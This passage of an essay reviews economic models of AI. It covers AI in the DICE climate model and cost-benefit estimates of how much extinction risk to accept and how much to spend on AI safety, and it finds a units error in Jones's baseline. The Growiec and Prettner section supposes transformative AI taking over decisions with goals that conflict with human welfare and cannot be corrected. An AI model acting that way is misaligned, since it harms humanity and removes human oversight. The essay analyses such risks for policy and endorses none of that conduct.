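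The podcast hosts still saw value in the model. They praised its distinction between computing for training and computing for running AI, which Benzell had not seen other economists treat carefully. Fradkin thought the model was mainly useful for connecting technologists and economists, because its assumptions are explicit and people can dispute them. Benzell added that when combining numbers from two fields produces an absurd result, some of the numbers may be wrong.

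A similar dispute took place in 2025 over *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the roughly 300-line forecasting model behind the scenario and objected to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models". *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply from someone who works on AI governance, doubts that there are good plans that would work however fast AI advances, and argues that failing to prepare for fast progress could be much worse than preparing too early. Pindyck used much the same reasoning when he rejected IAMs but supported a carbon tax as insurance. The argument is a reason to prepare, but it would hold without the model, so it does not make the model's dates more reliable.

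### AI growth inside a climate model

Another approach is to model AI within DICE itself. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI industry to DICE-2023. The industry has its own capital and workers, and its output speeds up productivity growth and automates some labor. In the model, AI data centers emit more carbon dioxide per dollar of capital than the rest of the economy, but AI also makes other industries cleaner and helps people adapt to warming.

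The last effect changes the damage function. With enough AI capital, damage at 3 °C of warming could fall from 3.12 percent of output to 1.81 percent. Half of that reduction requires about 54 times the initial AI capital, a level the model reaches by 2050.

Ye and colleagues considered one future in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and another in which it starts a new industrial revolution. The table is for the case where current climate policies continue.

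| | No AI | Like earlier information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100, tons of carbon dioxide | 62 billion | 76 billion | 111 billion |
| Extra warming by 2100 | none | 0.1 °C | 0.8 °C |
| SCC for a ton emitted in 2050, 2019 dollars | $166 | $126 | $425 |
| Share of AI's economic gain lost to extra warming | none | about a fifth | about a quarter |

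The column without AI comes from their own runs, which use a constant discount rate and differ somewhat from the official baseline.

AI raises emissions in both futures. To offset this, its applications would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28 percent in the milder future and 90 percent in the other. A carbon tax at the best level would reduce the loss to about 4 percent of AI's gain in the first case and 1 percent in the second. Climate policy also makes AI a better investment, because less warming leaves a larger economy in which to use AI. Limiting warming to 2 °C raises the best rate of AI investment in 2100 from 5.1 to 12.7 percent of output in the industrial-revolution case.

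The lower SCC in the milder future depends entirely on adaptation. Without adaptation, the SCC for 2050 is $171, slightly above the $166 in a world with no AI. Whether AI raises or lowers the SCC therefore depends on the estimate of how far AI could reduce damage, and no one has yet observed adaptation on that scale.

Ye and colleagues had little direct evidence for the faster future, so they relied on growth rates from past industrial revolutions. In that future, warming reaches 4.2 °C by 2100, beyond the range for which Barrage and Nordhaus fitted their damage function. Tests by Ye and colleagues also show that the damage function and the discount rate affect the best carbon price far more than AI's own emissions do.

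## Valuing the reduction of AI's existential risk

GATE cannot show how much danger is worth accepting for faster growth, but a few economists have built small models to answer that question. They treat an AI catastrophe as a risk that everyone dies and price that risk using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which US agencies already use for rules on road safety and air pollution.

### Growth against extinction

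The Stanford economist Charles Jones began with a single decision. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a chance, p, of killing everyone in each year of use. Society can stop at any time and keep the living standard it has reached. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as:

p × v < 10%

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A VSL of $10 million for someone with 40 years left makes a year of life worth $250,000, or about 6 times what an average American consumes. If p is 1 percent, the expected loss from another year of use is 6 percent and the gain is 10 percent, so society should go ahead. But v rises as people get richer, and society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on η, the elasticity of marginal utility.

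| η | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If p is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent from the start, and society should not use the AI at all for any of these values of η. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

A second model in the same paper replaces the yearly danger with a one-time gamble. Society either keeps growing by 2 percent a year or adopts the AI, which may kill everyone immediately. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept.

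| η | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth is worth little when η is 2. If today's consumption is 1, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c, which gives 6 today and can never exceed 7, so a 1 in 7 chance of extinction would cancel the whole gain from infinite wealth. The figure in the table is half that because ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same gain.

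An extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does, and halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Longer lives also change the effect of the discount rate. In DICE, a lower rate strengthens the case for caution. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and η at 2, a lower rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't change the death rate, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate.

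### How much to spend on safety

Jones then assumed that companies will build advanced AI anyway, and asked what it would be worth paying to make it safer. The opening calculation in Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, needs only the VSL:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That amount, the value of avoiding a 1 percent risk of death, exceeds a year of US output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, which Jones puts at about 5 percent of output. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent, though Jones does not claim that this was the right amount.

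The calculation assumes that the money removes the entire risk. Jones's full model drops that assumption:

remaining risk = p × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^Y]

In this model, p is the one-time risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and Y is total spending, measured in years of output. The parameter ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year of output would eliminate. In the baseline, p is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, the danger arrives after ten years, and the welfare of future generations gets no weight.

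Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years. Changing one input at a time gives figures from 5.9 to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with p between 0 and 2 percent, φ between 0 and 1, and similarly wide ranges for most other inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output across these runs. Spending at least 1 percent was justified in 65 percent of them, and spending nothing was best in 33 percent.

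But the baseline answer is inconsistent with the opening calculation. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be a mix-up of units. The model measures spending in ten-year blocks of output but the value of life in single years of consumption, so it overvalues life by a factor of ten.

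With both in the same unit, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. Jones's 15.8 percent is correct for a 10 percent risk of extinction, and a 5 percent risk justifies spending 8.3 percent of output. Spending 1 percent of output a year requires a risk of about 2.6 percent. By a rough estimate, some spending would then be justified in only about one in six of the simulations, or about half if the risk could be as high as 10 percent.

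The headline finding therefore holds for people who think the danger is well above Jones's baseline, as many AI researchers do. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though these estimates were not limited to the next decade. Giving weight to future people also strengthens the case for spending. If one future generation counts as much as Jones suggests, a 1 percent risk justifies spending about 2.7 percent of output a year, even in consistent units.

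### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Jones treats the danger as a single event. Growiec and Prettner (2026) split it into steps in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, p₄ is the probability that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them.

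chance of doom = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four probabilities at 50 percent gives an overall probability of 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner found no expert estimates of the separate steps, so they chose values that reproduce the overall estimates of well-known people. Those overall estimates range from below 0.01 percent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to above 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development.

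They then asked how much risk society should accept to let AI take over and speed up growth. The table uses a δ of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent a year after a takeover and 1.75 percent without one. The last column uses the same equations with Jones's value for a year of life, which is 6 years of consumption.

| η | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | The same chance with Jones's value of life |
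|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years | anything below 100% | anything below 100% |
| 1 | 42 years | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% | 8% |

In their results, a small increase in η greatly reduces the extinction risk that society should accept. At an η of 1, society should accept almost even odds of extinction, but at 1.5, the value they prefer, it should refuse a risk of 1 in 300.

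Much of this reversal comes from Growiec and Prettner's assumption about subsistence, the level of consumption at which they set the utility of life to zero. Their numbers imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which would mean a person could survive on about a dollar a year. With η at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. Replacing this with Jones's figure of 6, which is based on what people actually pay for safety, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 16 percent. A higher η still lowers the acceptable risk, but raising η from 1 to 2 now lowers it by a factor of 7 or 8 instead of about 40,000.

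Growiec and Prettner also calculated what society should pay to make AI safe if nobody can stop its development. With η at 1, removing a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. They add that even LeCun's estimate would justify paying at least 10 percent. But that calculation assumes an AI takeover will happen and sets p₃ and p₄ at 1 percent each, which makes the risk about 2 percent, or about 200 times LeCun's figure.

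Actual spending is tiny by comparison. They cite an estimate of about $50 million in 2020 for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The same economists offer one explanation in *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), where they argue that the danger itself makes people impatient. If there is a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year, people discount the future by about an extra percentage point, which makes investments whose benefits come later, including investments in safety, less attractive.

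### An ordinary cost-benefit case

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley and the researcher Carl Shulman avoid utility functions by applying the US government's usual method to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They calculate that an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century: 10 percent for AI, 5 percent for nuclear war and 3 percent for pandemics.

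The package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and that each of 330 million Americans has a 5 in 9 chance of dying if one happens. That saves about 181,500 lives on average. They use the lowest VSL in the Department of Transportation's range, $7 million, and discount ten years at 7 percent:

181,500 × $7 million / 1.07¹⁰ = about $646 billion

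The benefits exceed the costs even without counting lives saved abroad. With a VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 percent and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are 20 times the costs.

The result depends on the estimate that the package reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the reduction is below about 0.06 points, the package fails the conservative version of the test. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This is a judgment, and they say they don't have the space to defend it fully.

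The judgment is also far more optimistic than Jones's. The package costs about 1.3 percent of one year's US output, so it removes roughly 20 times as much risk per dollar as the first dollar spent in Jones's baseline. Part of the difference may be that most of the package goes to pandemics, where governments know what to buy, such as protective equipment and vaccines, and at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance.

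### A large but finite loss

Weitzman's dismal theorem produces an infinite sum because the value of civilization can rise without limit. These cost-benefit calculations instead value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, more than 100 times the country's yearly output. But avoiding a one in a billion chance of losing them all is worth only $3.4 million, so tiny probabilities do not dominate the result.

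This solution requires applying the VSL to a risk larger than those for which it has been measured. Economists usually estimate it from risks of about 1 in 10,000, which people will pay roughly $1,000 to avoid. Jones applies it to a risk 100 times as large, which at the same VSL would be worth $100,000 to avoid. Few people could pay that much in a year, which is one reason to expect a lower value per life for large risks.

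In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) tested the assumption against government spending on deflecting asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone. The United States has spent up to about $3 billion. If that halved the risk of an impact that destroys the country, it implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for life after a ten-year wait. Chevalier suggests that people may mind extinction less than the sum of individual deaths, or may misjudge very small risks. Governments may also be waiting for others to pay, since a deflected asteroid or a safer AI protects every country.

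Actual spending isn't a reliable guide to what governments should spend, but the asteroid case weakens the claim that large budgets follow from values people already act on. On the other hand, Jones notes that many people think a 10 percent chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, while the two are equally bad in the model.

Counting future generations can bring Weitzman's problem back. If trillions of people might live later, the loss becomes so large that almost any sacrifice seems justified. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments could never adopt a policy that demands such sacrifices, so they count only the interests of people alive now.

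Officials have begun to cite this work. Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister in the Australian government, discussed Jones as well as Growiec and Prettner in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh compared Jones's result with the dismal theorem and noted that it needs no fat tail. The lecture gives Jones's baseline as above 8 percent of output, but that figure is the average of the simulations. Leigh used the figures to argue that extinction deserves economists' attention, and said he did not aim to advocate a single policy. The Stanford business school has also promoted the numbers. Gilson (2026) reports there that Jones wants spending of at least 1 percent of US output, or more than $310 billion a year.

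### Measurements, values and guesses

Pindyck complained that the most influential inputs to climate models had the least evidence behind them. The AI models are much smaller, so their inputs are easy to list.

| Input | Basis | Range in this literature |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | Measured, for small risks to individuals | $5 million to $16.5 million |
| η | Partly measured, partly a value judgment | 0.3 to 3 |
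| Weight on future generations | Value judgment | None to overwhelming |
| Chance of extinction from AI | Guess | Below 0.01% to above 95% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | Guess | 0 to 100% |
| Risk removed per dollar | Guess | At least a factor of 20 |

Estimates of η conflict. Economists who study how people handle financial risk often find values above 1, and Growiec and Prettner rely on such studies. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, derives η from the VSL. People with 10 percent more income typically pay 5 to 10 percent more for safety, which in Jones's model implies an η of only 0.3 to 0.8. The difference matters because utility is bounded only if η is above 1. Economists therefore can't estimate η precisely enough to determine whether society should build a dangerous but very productive AI.

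How much to spend on safety depends far less on η. It depends mainly on the chance of extinction and how far spending lowers it, and the evidence for both is worse than for any major input to DICE. Economists have data from about 1 °C of warming, but no comparable data for extinction from AI. Lashkari also warns that AI researchers' survey answers may depend on how the questions are framed. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what it would gain by doing so.

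The models also assume that governments can buy safety separately. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast AI develops. If a safety rule delays a cure for cancer, the delay should count against the rule. If safety research makes AI more useful and speeds up its deployment, some of the benefit disappears. Jones's first paper covers the speed of AI and the second covers safety spending, but neither lets society choose both together.

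Spending at least 1 percent of output is justified in 65 percent of Jones's runs, but as in the climate simulations, that share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The evidence does not establish that a risk of 0.1 percent is exactly as likely as one of 1.9 percent, or that the risk cannot exceed 2 percent.

Smaller budgets are much easier to defend. On Shulman and Thornley's most conservative values, their $10 billion for AI is worth spending if it lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at 0.1 percent would need to believe that the money eliminates about a sixty-fifth of that risk. Spending $310 billion every year for a decade is 310 times as expensive, and justifying it requires correspondingly stronger beliefs about the danger, about what the money can achieve, or about the value of people not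 yet born.
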